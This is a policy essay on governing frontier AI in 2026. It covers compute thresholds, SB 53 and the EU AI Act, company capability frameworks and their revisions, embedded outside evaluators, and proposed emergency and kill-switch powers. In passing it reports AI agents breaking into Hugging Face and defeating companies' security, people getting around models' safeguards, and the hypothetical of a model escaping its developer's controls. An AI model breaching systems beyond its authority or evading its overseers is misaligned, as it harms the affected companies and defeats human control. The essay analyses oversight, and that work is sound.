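In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the order was aimed at later models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois kept the 10^26 threshold. European negotiators had settled on 10^25, which was low enough to include GPT-4.

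If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 such chips would need about 97 days to reach 10^26 operations and less than ten days to reach 10^25.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A developer also can't lower the number of operations counted by choosing an easier test. The main argument against it is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation.

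The laws count more than the first round of training. California adds the operations used in the original training run to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to refine would therefore exceed the state's 10^26 threshold. The EU also counts operations spent on generating artificial training data, which California's text doesn't mention. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that a company whose model exceeds 10^25 operations must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office gives it a waiver.

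In the fall of 2026, where to set the threshold became a political fight. Anthropic had drafted a federal bill that set it at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that this threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

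Sacks's concern about fixed costs is reasonable, but lawmakers can address it with a revenue test, as California did for its heaviest duties. The hundredfold gap was a fair description of the frontier for only four days.

### What the 10^26 line leaves out

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall below the American threshold even after counting everything California counts.

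Anthropic can still fall under California's SB 53, which applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the line. Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out such models, and Anthropic has published a safety framework under the law, which suggests that it considers itself covered. But its main duties under the law apply to particular models. Kodama and Chen quote the law as requiring reports of critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the required safety framework also covers those models. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

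| Model | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations | Incident and transparency reports required | Covered |
| 5 × 10^25, from a developer that also has a model above 10^26 | Developer covered, but no duty to report incidents with this model | Covered |
| 5 × 10^25, from a developer with no model above 10^26 | Not covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10^24 | No duty to report incidents with this model | Normally not covered |

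SB 53's exemption for incidents with non-frontier models therefore covers most of the year's Claude models, even if one caused a death. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. The exclusion probably looked minor in September 2025, when many people expected the best models to keep using more computing power. The law firm Orrick warned in its summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that more models could cross the threshold over time.

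More models may still cross the 10^26 threshold, but training a model of any given ability now takes less computing. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same LessWrong post, guessed that techniques new in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, an equally capable model would now need about 10^26 by that estimate, and any further improvement would take it out of SB 53's coverage. If California leaves its threshold at 10^26, the law will cover fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Inflation had the opposite effect on FEMA's damage indicator, which more disasters met as prices rose.

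Outsiders can't easily check which models are covered. A common rule of thumb puts the operations for initial training at six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters at a time and 120 tokens for each. That gives

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26.

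After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov revised the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 operations. Both sets of assumptions had seemed plausible, but they produce estimates on opposite sides of the legal threshold. Anthropic knows the true number, and no rule requires that anyone else know it.

The California Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, as its *transparency in frontier ai act* explains. A lower threshold would cover most of the Claude models again but would need lowering further as efficiency improves. A rule covering every model that a large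 developer releases would last longer, and a company's revenue is easier to verify than its computing operations.

Anthropic has mixed interests in this dispute. The 10^25 threshold it proposed would cover many of its own models that fall below the 10^26 threshold, but it would also impose costs on smaller rivals, as Sacks complained. Anthropic may have known about both effects when it wrote the bill.

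### Could another measurement replace compute?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

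The biggest weakness of loss as a measure of capability is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between companies are rough, but the Sonnet models all came from Anthropic.

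Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety risks. A developer could honestly comply with the limit and still build a more dangerous model, whereas Chinese cities had an incentive to alter pollution readings without improving the air. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models AI does. This approach tracks the danger more closely but requires much more judgment than counting computing operations.

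### How companies judge capability

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers set capability thresholds by naming dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and then test models for them. In one kind of test, novices carry out a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in success between the two groups is called the model's "uplift".

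Anthropic ran a similar trial on planning and described it in the report released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. People who used the model scored an average of 63 percent on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, about 2.5 times the 25 percent average of people without it. Whether that is dangerous depends on what a plan that scores 63 percent would accomplish in the real world, which no company can safely test.

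The three leading developers follow similar procedures. The table describes their frameworks as they stood in late 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Who tests | Company staff, with some outside testers | Company staff, with some outside testers | Company staff, with some outside testers |
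| Who decides | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| What a crossing requires | A higher "AI Safety Level", such as ASL-3, with stronger protection against misuse and theft | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Safeguards, and a review of the safety case before release |

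Kodama and Chen note that the EU's code of practice also tells companies to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and recommends giving them at least twenty business days. A company can skip this if it judges, again on its own, that the new model is as safe as an earlier one.

How a company combines test results can matter as much as the tests themselves. Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold, so that each of three independent tests has a 50 percent chance of flagging it. Without falsifying any results, a company that declares a crossing when any test flags the model will do so 87.5 percent of the time, while one that requires all three flags will do so 12.5 percent of the time. Testers can also get a low score by making little effort to draw out what a model can do.

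The tests have become less informative as models have improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for AI research ability, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model at ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not get the right answer for the next model. Employees know the work better than outsiders do, but they also hold shares in the company and want its models released. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to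 AI research were getting harder to measure.

### When companies changed their own rules

A company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. Several revisions came close to a release.

| Date | Revision | Release nearby |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and adds a clause about rivals | o3, the next day |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop | Claude Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model, eight days later |
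| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Gemini 3, two months later |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |

The timing of a revision is weak evidence by itself, because companies release models so often that almost any revision will fall near a release. Removing persuasion from OpenAI's framework probably made no difference to o3's release, because the company's recent models had scored "medium" on persuasion and the old framework blocked release only at a higher level. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and other rules.

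Anthropic's change in May 2025 looks more like a threshold being changed to fit a particular model. Opus 4 was about to need ASL-3 security, and the revision meant that this security no longer had to protect against some employees with access to systems that handle model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticized the company for weakening a requirement just before having to meet it. In Anthropic's defense, it published the change, and protecting weights from the people who work with them is very hard, though the company knew that when it wrote the original rule.

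The February 2026 revision was larger. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it to stop training or releasing models if it could not provide the safeguards it had promised. The new version dropped much of that unilateral commitment and put more weight on regular risk reports and public safety goals. Anthropic argued that evaluations often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. These arguments are serious, but they also mean that the commitment lasted until keeping it was likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

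All three companies had already reserved some room to follow their rivals:

- **Anthropic's** 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.
- **OpenAI's** 2025 framework allows an adjustment if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the danger.
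- **Google DeepMind's** February 2025 framework made its adoption of the protocols partly dependent on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The usual justification for letting a company loosen its safeguards after a rival moves first is that one company's restraint does little good if the same danger is available elsewhere. But each company decides for itself when a rival has moved first. If two companies have clauses allowing this, a mistaken belief about one model could lead both to loosen their safeguards.

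SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, but it sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The company must publish a justification within 30 days. The law may also give companies a reason to promise less in the first place.

### Declaring a crossing without proof

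Some companies have taken precautions without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A few weeks later Google took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests gave an early warning about weapons.

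*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A company trying to hide danger would not have done that. But OpenAI also released the model. The 2025 version of the framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI must have either concluded that it had done so or changed the rule. Either way, OpenAI itself decided both that the model had crossed the threshold and what would happen as a result.

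OpenAI disclosed less under the framework it had written for regulators. In that document, published in May 2026, it promised to assess each new model in four areas (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini found no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies are free to choose their rules but then have to follow them.

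OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the May framework explains how its existing practices line up with regulations. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which the Preparedness Framework covers, but less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

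### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

In the fall of 2026, outsiders began working inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, so they could verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much AI contributes to building new models. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access much like its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

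The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

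Readers therefore know where the redactions are, which is more than FEMA discloses about a refused disaster request, but they still have to trust METR about what was redacted. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain, so even complete access doesn't settle a marginal case.

It is still better than reviewing a company's paperwork. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, but it was reviewing a case that Anthropic had assembled.

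OpenAI followed in November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Access matters most for models that the public never sees. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had scored 54.8 percent. The report covered events only up to July 15, which thezvi considered a long lag at the current pace. An evaluator working inside the company could learn of such a model within days.

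The evaluators can contradict a company in public, but the company still decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. As Ziosi notes, California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and leaves government to verify it. California may change this. In November the Governor released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A proposed ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) summarized in January, would have a new state commission define a capability threshold.

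### What the disaster record predicts

Judging by the disaster record, companies will classify clearly dangerous and clearly harmless models correctly, and commercial interests will influence how they classify the cases in between. In the s + v model, v depends mostly on whether the safeguards are ready. Suppose the threshold is 10. If declaring a crossing would delay a release and make v equal to −3, the company will declare one only when measured capability exceeds 13. If the company has already built the safeguards, declaring does it almost no harm and may earn it some credit for caution. If v is then +1, the company will declare a crossing whenever measured capability exceeds 9.

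This explains how companies can make precautionary declarations and still under-declare. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it released Opus 4, so its caution over that model is weak evidence of what it would do if a finished model needed protections the company didn't have. The theoretical model also predicts that companies will loosen requirements more often when a marginal release is near, and that career evaluators will find more threshold crossings than company leaders do, much as FEMA's assessments were less biased when a civil servant oversaw them.

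These predictions would be weaker if a company declared a crossing before its safeguards were ready and held back a profitable model while a rival sold a similar one. They would also be weaker if embedded evaluators with full access agreed with the company's rating in a series of marginal cases, or if past versions of companies' rules showed that companies tighten them before releases as often as they loosen them.

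There is a little evidence of the first kind. Nesov's comment cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company has delayed a large training run until January 2027. The delay is costly, but Anthropic chose it as part of a campaign to slow the whole industry, not because a test had shown that a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic has also not released Model 2. The model may be too dangerous to release or, as thezvi suggests, specialized for internal work.

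Researchers can't yet test the predictions the way they tested disaster declarations. Reeves had hundreds of declarations and an independent record of losses. The three leading AI developers have made perhaps a few dozen threshold decisions, and the best measurements of what their models could do still come mostly from the developers themselves.

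## Who could declare an AI emergency, and would they?

In the United States, the president could declare an AI emergency today, and no law defines what would count as one. A declaration wouldn't by itself stop a dangerous model, because Congress wrote the powers that come with it for other purposes. But the government can also act without declaring an emergency. In June 2026, an export control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Proposals from November would create powers designed for AI, though California's plan and the newest congressional outline don't specify what evidence would justify using them.

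### Powers a president already has

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare a national emergency but does not define the term. The president must tell Congress, publish the declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, but renewal has become routine. Presidents have kept Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than four decades.

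The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not bind the executive in this way. Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, instead of 218 and 51. Both houses voted in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. The president has at least as much discretion over national emergencies as over disaster aid, and does not need a governor's request to declare one.

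Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 more than any other emergency law. It lets them block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but only in response to an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. President Biden relied on the act in August 2023, when he declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and restricted American investment in them. The act is poorly suited to a domestic danger. If an American company's model escaped its controls in an American data center, a president would have to find a foreign element in the threat to use the act, such as hackers abroad who might steal the model.

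In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this act did not authorize the tariffs Trump had imposed after declaring emergencies over drugs and trade deficits. The Court did not strike down the emergency declarations. A company challenging an AI order would therefore have a better chance arguing that the statute doesn't allow that kind of order than arguing that no emergency existed.

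The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring an emergency. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and demand information from industry. It is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. Biden's 2023 order requiring reports on large AI models relied on the act. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without the limits the company had placed on military use.

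### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. If a company can't readily check each user's nationality, disabling a model for everyone may be the only quick way to comply with such an order.

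The US government ordered Anthropic to halt foreign access to its top models but gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), which describes the order as a reversal of US policy.

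Combs (2026) asked in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* whether this was over-declaration. Anthropic had quarreled with the administration only months earlier, and the government published no evidence. But a way around a powerful model's safeguards is a legitimate reason to act quickly, and publishing the details might have helped others copy it. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the government was protecting national security or punishing the company.

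Courts offer limited help because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules for reviewing agency decisions, although a company can still raise constitutional objections. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), by Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, treats the controls as unprecedented. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) takes the episode as evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation.

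By October the administration had a broader but less visible system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes an unpublished federal framework that amounts to licensing AI models, and notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it. Under such a system the government could hold back a model without issuing a declaration that a court or a journalist could examine.

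### The European Union and China

The European Commission has a clearer legal power to take a model off the market. Under the AI Act, it can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse, with a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a serious risk. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts. The Commission can act without declaring an emergency, which removes one opportunity for political posturing, but it still has to judge how serious the risk is.

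China's government revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI safety among the dangers officials must prepare for. The plan is a general framework, and ministries and local governments write more detailed plans under it. Including AI safety makes it easier for officials to prepare for an AI emergency, but it doesn't set the level of harm at which one would be declared.

Few countries appear ready to use such powers well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found evident gaps in emergency response and in learning from incidents. It used public information up to August 31, so it could have missed classified plans.

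### What the November proposals would add

California's proposal grew out of Governor Newsom's September order, which Kuang reported had revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Four outside experts advised the state on the resulting report, which it released on November 18.

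The Governor of California says a report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

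Making the state wait for a refusal gives companies a chance to act first, which limits unnecessary emergency declarations. But officials must also learn of the danger in time, and two days is a long wait if AI agents are already attacking other companies' systems.

A day later three members of Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", with due process for companies, and would let states adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, and their announcement does not specify which official would decide to use the emergency authority, how long an order would last or who would review it.

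The FRONTIER Act deals with review in more detail. Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary who issued the order would have to justify it. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal from there. Congress would receive a copy of every order and a report twice a year. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, given in the office's *The Frontier Act*, uses the same casualty threshold as California's SB 53, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

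The July version would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented an order like the one in June, or it might only have changed its wording, since an administration could say it was controlling exports to protect national security without mentioning catastrophe.

According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the November update would add an Office of AI Security, broader incident reporting and penalties for near misses. The update would also set a federal floor for state laws, whereas the July version would have barred states from imposing some new duties on developers.

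Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a different approach, in which the government could block risky training, relying on mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Blocking training would let the government act before anyone could use or steal the model. But officials would have to rely on a forecast of what an unfinished model might do, and they would need more discretion to act on it. The waiting period would not require a finding of emergency, but someone would still have to decide which models were "much stronger", and a developer in a hurry would have reason to describe an advance as modest.

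Lawmakers and companies had put forward other versions earlier in the year. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two House members introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The orders could range from slowing a model down to a full shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission that could issue emergency orders over "imminent catastrophic harm", according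 to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

Politico obtained Anthropic's own draft bill in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if it found a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

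| Proposal | Who would decide | What would justify an order | Checks on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November | The state | "An emergency", after a company refuses to act | None in the announcement |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | "Due process", not yet spelled out |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A cabinet secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Fast hearing, courts, reports to Congress |
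| Amodei's plan | Government | Risky training | Evidence from outside testers |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Homeland Security secretary, consulting two other officials | Risk of catastrophic harm | Company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties, from one of three causes | Narrow standard; outside evaluators |

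Bureau of AI points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are judgments rather than measurements. The numbers in Anthropic's draft are less helpful than they look, because officials would have to estimate damage that had not happened yet. One reviewer might put the expected loss from an escaped model at $200 million and another at $5 billion, and neither could prove the other wrong in the hours available.

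The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. To meet the threshold in Anthropic's draft or SB 53, officials would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something far worse. A threshold of "serious and immediate danger" would have been easier to meet, but also easier to abuse.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests settling in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. It might claim, for example, that the system can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. The company would have 24 hours to notify an agency, which could then coordinate emergency containment.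 Officials would at least know which safety claim was in doubt. But the company would write the claims, and it could make them so vague that it would be hard to show an event had weakened them.

An order not to publish research or release a model's weights might count as blocking speech in advance. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional and allow them only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, so the government could need stronger evidence than the statute authorizing the order required. An order to stop running a model on a company's computers may not count as blocking speech.

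### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic's draft bill gives the charge some support, because it would override some state laws and let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would also effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Anthropic had just lost two models to an unexplained order, so it would gain a good deal from a law that defined when the government could do that.

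Anthropic replied, in a statement to Politico that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June. Better replies are that the rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. Limits on a shutdown power also protect every developer, including small ones that could not survive a mistaken order.

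Both sides can be partly right, because a rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposed it. Capture is a stronger objection to some provisions than to others. The case for letting government block a dangerous training run doesn't depend on who suggested it. But a company's proposal for who pays its evaluators deserves suspicion. California's panel recommended that the state consider assigning evaluators itself.

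### How governments have used emergency powers

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency powers. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that, for natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more of these powers. If the powers worked as intended, fewer people should have died there.

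Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this result. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Basic human rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. But countries with weak public services may have written stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, and statistical controls can't fully rule out that this, rather than the powers themselves, explains the deaths. The finding is still a reason to doubt that a broader emergency power over AI would automatically make people safer.

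American terror alerts are a closer parallel to an AI emergency, because officials judged a threat from evidence the public could not see. From 2002 to 2011 the Department of Homeland Security ranked the danger on a five-color scale, from green to red, without publishing a measurable trigger for any color.

In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), the sociologist Robb Willer compared the government's terror warnings with Gallup polls taken between 2001 and 2004. He found that President George W. Bush's approval rose by an average of about 2.75 percentage points after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, although the warnings contained no economic news. Willer could not determine how long the effects lasted. The study covers one president in an unusual period, and it shows that the White House could benefit politically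 from warnings, but not that it issued any for that reason.

Osama bin Laden released a video a few days before the 2004 presidential election. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, that Attorney General John Ashcroft and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pressed for a higher alert, and that he wondered whether the reason was security or politics. Other officials denied any political motive, and Ridge later softened the suggestion. The department did not raise the alert. The episode is therefore weak evidence of misuse, but it shows that without stated criteria for raising the alert, even a cabinet member who took part in the discussion could not be sure of his colleagues' reasons.

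### Over-declaration or under-declaration?

A governor usually gains from declaring a disaster, while a government often loses from reporting an outbreak. The political gain from declaring an AI emergency depends on whose model is involved.

Suppose an order is justified when a model's danger exceeds 10. A president who wants to punish a company might have a v of +3 and would act against its model at anything above 7. The same president might see another company as a national champion, with a v of −4, and leave its model alone until the danger passed 14. Equally dangerous models from the two companies would get opposite treatment if their danger fell between 7 and 14. If dangers were spread evenly from 0 to 20, this would happen in 35 percent of cases.

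The events of 2026 are consistent with such a gap but can't establish it. In June the administration issued a sweeping order against Anthropic over a risk it did not explain. Its known public response to OpenAI's break-in the following month was milder. It consisted of guidance, a voluntary accord and a task force, and mostly came in the fall. Differences between the cases could justify the difference in treatment. Export controls are designed to restrict foreigners' access, while the break-in involved a company's own tests, and OpenAI had disclosed it.

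The task force's first steps also suggest that it is more willing to issue warnings than binding orders. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

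Politicians have reasons not to declare an AI emergency. Shutting down a leading model could lower share prices, interrupt the work of everyone who relies on it and let Chinese developers catch up. Some of these are real harms that a careful official should weigh, just as WHO has weighed the effects of border closures. But an official who calls the danger small in order to avoid these harms is under-declaring.

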